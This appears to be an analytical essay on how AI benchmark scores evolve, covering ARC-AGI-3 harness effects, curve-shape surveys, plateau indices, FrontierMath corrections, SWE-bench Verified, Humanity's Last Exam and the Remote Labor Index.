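| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

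The launch score and Sol's come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the latest score comes from Faisal. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had beaten before. Because time was short, ARC Prize tested it on the games only at its second-highest reasoning setting. Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at its highest setting, but it was still far from mastering the games.

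The standard harness has changed slightly. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which announced the model's score, linked to a reworded prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes forward. It also announced a limit on the cost of each game, because testing Opus 4.8 had cost more than $10,000. The new prompt may have contributed to the rise from 0.5% to 1.5%, but it can hardly explain the much larger rises afterwards.

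### What GPT-5.6 Sol forgot

Sol's 7.8% puzzled OpenAI's researchers because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. When they examined its attempts, they found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, a single grid takes 4,096 characters, so the model could see about 42 grids at most. People need about 50 actions to complete level 6 of the public game vc33. A model that took as many actions would no longer be able to see the start of that level by the time it finished.

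OpenAI then ran the games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, summarizes older parts of a conversation instead of deleting them. Together they raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to one-sixth.

Forgetting is especially harmful in a game whose rules the player has to discover. Suppose people and a solver both need ten actions to work out what the keys do and ten more to finish a level. If the solver forgets what the keys do and has to work it out again, it takes 30 actions and scores 44%. If it has to do so twice, it takes 40 and scores 25%. Forgetting lowers the score more in later levels, which rely on rules from earlier ones and carry the most weight.

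The harness was only part of the cause, because Sol could have written what it needed in its replies, which stayed in the conversation until the length limit pushed them out. But OpenAI trains its models to think in private messages that remain available, so Sol probably had little practice at writing notes for when those messages were gone.

This also changes how to read an earlier study of failures, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, in which ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%. Both models often identified what a key did but not what it was for, and they failed to build on levels they had solved. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions under the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. It kept that assumption on the second level and never recovered.

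Lost reasoning could account for some of the failures to carry lessons from one level to the next. It is a poor explanation for Opus 4.7's click, because the model had retained its theory, which was wrong. It also does not explain why GPT-5.5 misidentified ls20 as the arcade game Breakout.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize started publishing scores from a second harness, the Provider Adapter, alongside the standard one. The adapter uses features provided by the model's developer to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to summarize long conversations. Both columns below show scores on the semi-private games.

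| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses the best result from each column, but those results come from different effort settings. The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort.

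With the standard harness, Astra's score depended heavily on how much it could think before each move. With the adapter, the amount of thinking hardly affected the score, probably because the model did not have to work out the game again each time. Oddly, Astra scored 35.2% with no private reasoning, twice its score at low effort. This may be because it did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness kept.

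The 99.9% run with the adapter also cost less, at $18,817 (about $342 a game) compared with $26,098 for the standard run at maximum effort. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. A model that understood a game usually played it about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need much more trial and error even on games they could finish.

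The gap has persisted in newer models. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. The models are only 2.5 points apart with the adapter, so the test barely distinguishes them. They are about 20 points apart with the standard harness, although some of that difference may reflect how well each model takes notes.

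### Harnesses built for unfamiliar games

Other groups went further and gave models tools. The most detailed account is Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*. Their harness, also called Schema, has the model write its understanding of a game as a program, in a refinement loop like those used on ARC-AGI-2:

1. The model writes a program that takes the current grid and an action and predicts the next grid.
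2. The harness runs the program on every move made so far and reports each wrong prediction, so that the model can correct the program.
3. The model searches inside the program for a series of actions that reaches a goal. This uses no moves in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the real grid differs from the prediction.

Combining these results with OpenAI's gives four scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 25 public games, all at maximum effort.

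| Set-up | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Standard harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept and old context summarized | 38.3% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | 62.3% |
| Schema | 96.7% |

Codex lets a model keep notes in files and run code, which probably explains most of its lead over the two settings alone. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Anthropic's coding tool and 99.2% in Schema, where it used 57% as many actions as the human standard.

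Zeng and colleagues removed parts of the harness one at a time to see which mattered, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions. The full harness scored 72.9%. The score fell to 58.8% when the model described the rules in ordinary prose instead of a program, to 62.3% without the check against past moves, and to 59.2% without the planning tools. It fell the most, to 52.4%, without the stop after a wrong prediction. In one level of ls20, the model acted as if it could reuse a refuelling station, continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, and ran out of energy.

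The advantage of a program over prose notes is related to the forgetting that hurt Sol. Prose notes lose detail each time a model rewrites or shortens them, and they are hard to check against everything that has happened, whereas a program can be rerun on the whole history. On a level of cn04 that involves fitting pieces together, the model needed 279 actions with a program and 1,219 with prose.

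These results also depend on RHAE's rule that only game moves count, because Schema replaces many moves with computation. The rule is defensible if the aim is to measure how much experience a solver needs, but the human testers had no code to run and no scratch pad.

Zeng and colleagues first announced a score of about 99% in July. To get it, they used a stronger model to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the higher of the two scores. The later 99.2% comes from Fable 5 alone, so it doesn't have this problem.

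### Public scores and hidden games

All of the Schema scores are for the public games, which developers can study while building a harness. ARC Prize has published 342 recordings of people playing these games. To show how little a public score may mean, it also released a "harness" that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. Its official leaderboard excludes public-set scores.

News reports and company announcements have nevertheless mixed the two. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. With the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the gap on the logistic scale were the same with OpenAI's settings, 38.3% on the public games would correspond to about 25% on the semi-private ones, which is below Opus 5's score. This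 estimate is rough, but it is enough to make the headline doubtful.

NVIDIA (2026) made a similar comparison by running Opus 5 in AVO, a coding agent it had first used to speed up programs for graphics processors. This set-up finished all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%. NVIDIA presents this as a rise from a 30% baseline, which matches Opus 5's score on the semi-private games, so part of the 70-point difference probably comes from the public games being easier.

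### The 2026 competition

The offline competition is a better test of purpose-built harnesses because entrants never see the games used for final scoring. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered $850,000, including $700,000 for the first eligible entry to reach 100%. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, so nobody claimed the $700,000.

Tufa Labs had also won a trial competition in summer 2025, with 12.58% on three hidden games. Its entry was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen and then tried many of them. The score was far above the 0.51% that language models reached at launch, but it came from only three games, which were different from the ones the language models played.

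Frieder describes an entry from 2026 that scored 75.56% on the leaderboard shown during the competition. It ran Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model from Frieder's ARC-AGI-2 system, on a single graphics card for nine hours. Each agent tested its ideas about a game with short batches of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files that remained available after the earlier conversation was gone. Nobody trained the model on the test games.

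A compressed open model thus scored higher than GPT-6 Astra did with the standard harness. This shows that a good harness also helps on unseen games, even without a commercial model. It does not show that Qwen is the better model, because Frieder's system had a harness designed for these games and the hidden sets may differ.

### Which harness is fair

ARC Prize designed the standard harness to measure what a model can do with an unfamiliar problem and no special preparation, like a person who walks into the testing centre. If developers write strategies for these games into a harness, the score partly measures the developers' intelligence. A common harness also makes it easier to compare models from different companies. ARC Prize expects useful ideas from harnesses to end up in the models anyway, as happened with writing out a chain of thought.

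It supported this position with an early experiment. A team at Duke University built a harness when it had access to only three public games, and ARC Prize then tested the harness on the rest. On a version of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The technical report concludes that such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. But tr87 was also unseen, so the experiment shows that the benefit carries over to some games and not others.

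OpenAI argues that a test always measures a model together with its settings, and that those settings should match the ones people use. The standard harness discarded Sol's earlier reasoning, which the model had relied on in training and has in everyday use. ARC Prize says that human testers and models received identical information. That is true of the games and instructions, but testers could also remember their earlier reasoning, such as why they had pressed a key a minute before.

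The weakness of OpenAI's position is that each company could choose the settings that suit its model, so the scores would partly compare products rather than models. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had already put Sol at a disadvantage by testing it through an older interface that lacked features available to Claude. If so, some of the difference between Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2% came from the interface.

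Chollet replied that he accepts settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that any user of its API can turn on. He rejects harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but considered this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and costs.

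That permits the Provider Adapter and rules out a harness with hints about particular games. Schema is harder to classify. It is useful beyond ARC-AGI-3, since it also won all 21 public games of DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, where GPT-6 Astra won 19 with a basic harness at the same effort. But its prediction and planning tools suit turn-based games with fixed rules particularly well, and it is not a setting that every customer can switch on.

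### How much came from the models

The simplest way to separate better models from better harnesses is to keep one fixed. Comparing models from the same company also reduces the problem of unequal interfaces. With the standard harness, OpenAI's scores on the semi-private games rose from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's rose from 1.5% for Opus 4.8 to 30.2% for Opus 5 and 81.2% for Fable 5.2. Most of these gains must come from the models.

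The best semi-private score under any harness rose from 30.2% in July to 99.9% in early September. The new model accounts for about 32 of those 70 points when tested with the standard harness, and the change of harness accounts for the other 37. The split would be different if the adapter had been used from the start, because a better memory raises the score more for a model that can work out the rules.

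Progress was uneven even with the standard harness alone. The record, converted with the logistic formula and a slope of 1, rose by 1.1 units from March to the start of June, 4.7 units over the next three months, and 0.9 units from September to December. Steady progress along a single S-shaped curve would be a constant rise in these units. But three major models came out in those middle three months, and with so few data points, release dates strongly affect the shape. Scores also stayed near zero for only a few months, so this is a much weaker departure from the usual curve than ARC-AGI-1, where they stayed there for years.

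Companies may also have trained their models on games like these. Such training is less useful here than it was for the puzzles because the hidden games have different rules, but it could still have helped. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. ARC Prize had seen the model turn games into algebraic notation and work out equations for reflections, which suggests that it relied on more than familiarity with the format.

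## How common unusual curves are

Montezuma's Revenge and ARC are well known partly because their scores followed unusual curves, so they are a poor guide to how common such curves are. In the broadest survey, Ott and colleagues found that 22% of score histories stayed nearly flat and then rose sharply. Many of these may be S-shaped curves seen only in part, or may result from gaps in the records. Scores on four hard tests from the last few years all rose quickly, without the years near zero seen on ARC and Montezuma's Revenge.

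### A survey of 1,079 score histories

Ott and colleagues started with 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language, with results from 2008 to mid-2021. They took the scores from Papers With Code, a website that collected published results, and kept only score histories with at least five record scores spread over at least a year. That left 1,079 histories from 654 benchmarks, since one benchmark can have several metrics. They then grouped the histories by curve shape using a self-organizing map, a type of neural network.

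| Shape | Histories | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early levelling off | 378 | 35% |
| Flat stretch followed by a burst | 241 | 22% |

Before sorting, the researchers rescaled each history so that its lowest record became 0 and its highest became 1. A rise from 95.0% to 95.4% could therefore count as a burst as easily as one from 5% to 95%.

They did not test the groups against a logistic curve, and a single S-shaped curve can produce all three shapes. Suppose a benchmark's best scores, measured at even intervals, are 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The shape depends on which of these scores are in the database.

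| Scores in the database | After rescaling | Apparent shape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2%, 12%, 50% | 0, 0.21, 1 | Burst |
| 12%, 50%, 88% | 0, 0.50, 1 | Steady growth |
| 50%, 88%, 98% | 0, 0.79, 1 | Early levelling off |

Some of the 241 bursts were probably benchmarks that had just reached the steep part of their curve when the data ended.

Missing results can also create bursts. Ott and colleagues filled each gap in a history with the last known score, so if a score rose from 60% to 80% in four equal steps and the database lacked the three results in between, the history would show a plateau and then a 20-point jump. To estimate how many results were missing, the researchers sampled 365 of the papers that cite 20 of the datasets, and 14 of them reported a record. This implied about 291 record-setting papers in all, of which the database had 95, or about a third. Because the estimate relies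 on only 14 papers, the database's true share could be anywhere from a fifth to a little over half.

The survey may also have missed some of the most unusual curves. A test on which every program scores zero for years produces no new records in that time, so it may never reach the required five records. The survey had no separate group for scores that rose in stages. The 22% figure could therefore be too high or too low, and it mostly describes the specialised programs of the 2010s, not today's general-purpose language models.

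### Three curves fitted to five tests

Krakauer compared how well a logistic curve, a straight line and a Gompertz curve fit results from five language-model tests. The Gompertz curve is a lopsided S that is steepest 37% of the way up rather than halfway, so it takes longer to level off. The table shows the Akaike information criterion for each fit, which measures how far the curve lies from the data and adds a penalty of 2 for each adjustable parameter. Lower values are better.

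| Test | Data points | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 7 | **25.9** | 26.1 | 27.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | **16.7** | 16.8 | 29.6 |
| HumanEval (short programming exercises) | 10 | 35.8 | **34.7** | 37.0 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | **43.5** |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | **36.0** |

Most of the margins are small, but on GPQA Diamond the straight line did 13 points worse than either S-shaped curve. On GSM8K, the logistic curve lay closer to the data, but the line won by 0.8 points because it gets a 4-point advantage for having two adjustable numbers instead of four.

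On MATH, a straight line beat the logistic curve by 7.5 points, more than the advantage it gets from having fewer parameters. A logistic curve can imitate a straight line if its floor and ceiling are free to vary, so Krakauer's fitting presumably kept them within limits.

With so few points, the estimated ceilings are unreliable. The Gompertz curve for HumanEval levels off at 104%, which is impossible. The logistic curve for GPQA Diamond, fitted to data up to December 2025, levels off at 92%, but two models scored 93.0% and 94.5% in 2026, according to CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 complete review*. Krakauer also tried no curve with two separate climbs, so the comparison could not have identified a rise in stages.

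### Telling a stall from a ceiling

A flat stretch below 100% is a stall only if better systems could still have scored higher. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* calls a benchmark stagnant when the scores of the top models are too close to tell apart, and saturated when they are also near the highest score anyone could get. It measures closeness by comparing the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, with the standard error of that gap (SE), a measure of how much it could vary by chance:

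R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = e^(−R²)

An index near 1 means the top models are indistinguishable. Of the 60 language benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7.

The index alone cannot distinguish the two cases. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index was 0.92. On LiveBench, a mixed test whose makers regularly update the questions, the top five were about one point apart and the index was 0.99. But their scores were only around 79%, so this looks like a stall. Even that is uncertain, because models can improve without scoring higher if the new questions are harder than the old ones.

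The index also depends heavily on how the researchers estimated chance variation. They used the square root of the number of questions so that very large tests would not dominate, so LiveBench's 1,000 questions counted as about 32. Using all 1,000 would lower its index from 0.99 to about 0.70. When the researchers used the full number of questions for every benchmark, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five, although the overall ranking changed little.

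A more basic limitation is that the index uses scores from a single date. Five companies' models can be tied while all improve quickly, so detecting a stall requires scores from several dates.

### FrontierMath: a jump caused by corrections

Even the people who made a test can have difficulty finding its ceiling. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, which typically take a specialist several hours, though those in Tier 4, the hardest part, can take weeks. A model may run Python code and gets one point for a correct final answer, with no partial credit.

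GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% on the original FrontierMath Tier 4 problems in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% the following month. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in early 2026, and CodingFleet lists 39.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April.

Leaked problems could explain the rise, but GPT-5.4 Pro's results do not support this. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. The model solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the other 20, though the difference could be due to chance.

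In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The revised set came out on 12 June, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 then scored 88% on Tier 4 and GPT-5.5 about 75%.

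A chart that joined the old and new scores would show a jump of about 48 points in about two months, from GPT-5.5 Pro's 39.6% on the old problems to Fable 5's 88% on the new ones. But GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the new problems, only 13 points below Fable 5 and about 35 above GPT-5.5 Pro's old score. GPT-5.5 Pro is a different version of the model, and the test settings may have differed, but the corrections were large enough to account for the 35 points. The revision removed seven of the 48 Tier 4 problems and corrected twelve. GPT-5.5 Pro had solved 19 of the original 48. If it had failed all the removed and corrected problems, and could solve all twelve once corrected, its score would have become 31 of 41, or 76%.

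The errors also cast doubt on an earlier estimate of what models could do. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI counted a problem as within reach if any model had solved it in any run. It also gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten unsolved problems, and GPT-5 solved none of them. But if a third of the problems had fatal errors, even a perfect solver might have scored just below 70%, so the models' apparent limit may have been mostly due to errors in the test.

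Smaller changes had already affected the scores. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page, Epoch AI gave models ten times as much text to work with in November 2025 because they were increasingly running out. In January 2026, it found that its grader had rejected correct answers that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 gave to one Tier 4 problem.

### SWE-bench Verified: close to a single S

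The software-repair test SWE-bench Verified has a longer record. CodingFleet lists the successive scores of Anthropic's Claude models, and R&D World (2026) gives 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 for approved users. The last column gives the values of a logistic curve drawn through the first and last scores.

| Model released | Score | Logistic curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2024 | 33.4% | 33.4% |
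| October 2024 | 49.0% | 48% |
| February 2025 | 62.3% | 64% |
| November 2025 | 80.9% | 88% |
| June 2026 | 95.5% | 95.5% |

The curve is within two points of the scores for October 2024 and February 2025, and seven points too high for November 2025. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* cites SWE-bench Verified as a benchmark whose scores levelled off partly because of faulty tasks. OpenAI had found that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working fixes.

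Scores later rose to 95.5%, so these faults did not cap them in the low 80s. However, a model can pass a faulty check if it has learned which repair the check requires. OpenAI also reported that scores increasingly reflected a model's exposure to the software projects in the test, so the last part of the rise may be partly due to familiarity. On SWE-bench Pro, a separate test of the same kind, Mythos 5 scored 80.3%.

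### Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% in January 2025. By June 2026, Mythos 5 had reached 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, according to R&D World. Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

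A logistic curve drawn through the first and last of these scores reaches 56% in June 2026, close to Mythos 5's 59.0%. The first score was achieved without tools and the last with them, so the rise looks several points larger than it was.

Scores with tools stopped rising briefly in 2026. Mythos Preview scored 64.7%, Mythos 5 scored 64.5%, and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% (according to Vellum). Fable 5.2 then scored nine points higher. The pause was too short to call a plateau, and the models were still improving, as scores without tools rose from 56.8% to 60.9% over the same three models.

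The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often judges rate their work at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. These results show a fast rise but not the shape of the curve. Without Fable 5.2, the best of these scores would be about half as high.

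The next table converts the gains with the logistic formula and a slope of 1, so that they are comparable.

| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Units gained per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.4%, June 2024 | 95.5%, June 2026 | 1.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8%, January 2025 | 74.2%, November 2026 | 1.9 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original problems | 13%, October 2025 | 39.6%, April 2026 | 3.0 |
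| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 | 3.1 |

Language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed flat for an unusually long time for a recent hard test. Once the scores began to climb, they rose by a little over 3 units a year, which is not unusual for such a test.

### How filtering questions forces a low start

The first score on Humanity's Last Exam was low partly because Phan and colleagues tested each proposed question on leading models and rejected those the models could answer.

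Suppose a test-maker has 1,000 questions. The best current model always gets 300 of them right, gets another 300 right half the time, and never gets the other 400 right, so it scores about 45%. If the test-maker then drops every question the model answers correctly in one try, about 550 remain, including about 150 from the middle group and all 400 of the hardest. On a second try, the model gets about 75 of these right, or 14%, which is 31 points lower even though its ability has not changed.

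Filtering also makes later progress look faster. If a new model correctly answered every question in the middle group and half of the hardest questions, the best score on the full collection would rise from 45% to 80%, a gain of 35 points. On the filtered test, it would rise from 14% to 64%, a gain of 50 points.

Questions with wrong answers in the key are especially likely to pass the filter, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. If 50 of the original 1,000 questions had wrong answers and all 50 survived, their share would rise from 5% to 9%. Filtering can therefore lower the highest score a model can get by answering correctly, as well as the starting score.

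A filtered test can appear to have a long floor. Nearly all older and weaker models would score close to zero on it, so a chart that included them would show years without progress, even though those models had been improving on the questions that the test-maker removed.

The original ARC puzzles and the Atari games did not go through this kind of selection. Chollet based the puzzles on a theory of intelligence, and Atari's designers made the games for people, long before anyone used them to test AI. So early programs' low scores on both are better evidence of a real weakness in those programs. ARC-AGI-2 is more like Humanity's Last Exam, because its makers removed the puzzles that older search programs could solve.

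### What ARC and Atari had that the newer tests lack

The most important difference is probably timing. Montezuma's Revenge became an AI test before deep networks could play Atari games, and ARC-AGI-1 came out five years before the first reasoning models. SWE-bench Verified came out a month before those models, and the other three tests after them. When these four tests came out, the method that would raise their scores already existed or was about to appear, as with ARC-AGI-2.

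Montezuma's Revenge also had a single obstacle in front of every reward, and a program that scored no points had nothing to learn from, whereas a language model that scores zero on FrontierMath can still get better at mathematics. The newer tests also consist of many separate questions or projects, so a model that fails one can still succeed at others. ARC puzzles are separate too, but most of them require the same few abilities, such as reading a large grid and combining rules, so a model that lacks one fails most of the test. Humanity's Last Exam covers so many fields that a model that is weak in one loses only a few points.

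The newer tests also attracted attention much sooner than ARC-AGI-1 did, and their scores could rise faster if companies train specifically for the tests they publicise. Ho and colleagues checked for this by estimating each model's capability twice, once from tests whose scores the companies report and once from tests whose scores they do not. The first estimate was only 0.12 units higher, equal to less than three months of progress, and the difference could have been due to chance. But their data end in 2025, before most of the rises described here.

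All four of the newer tests use all-or-nothing scoring, so it does not distinguish them from ARC. The Remote Labor Index is the most extreme, since one serious flaw can fail a whole project, yet its best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. Such scoring may have helped keep ARC scores low, but it does not by itself keep a test's scores near zero for years.
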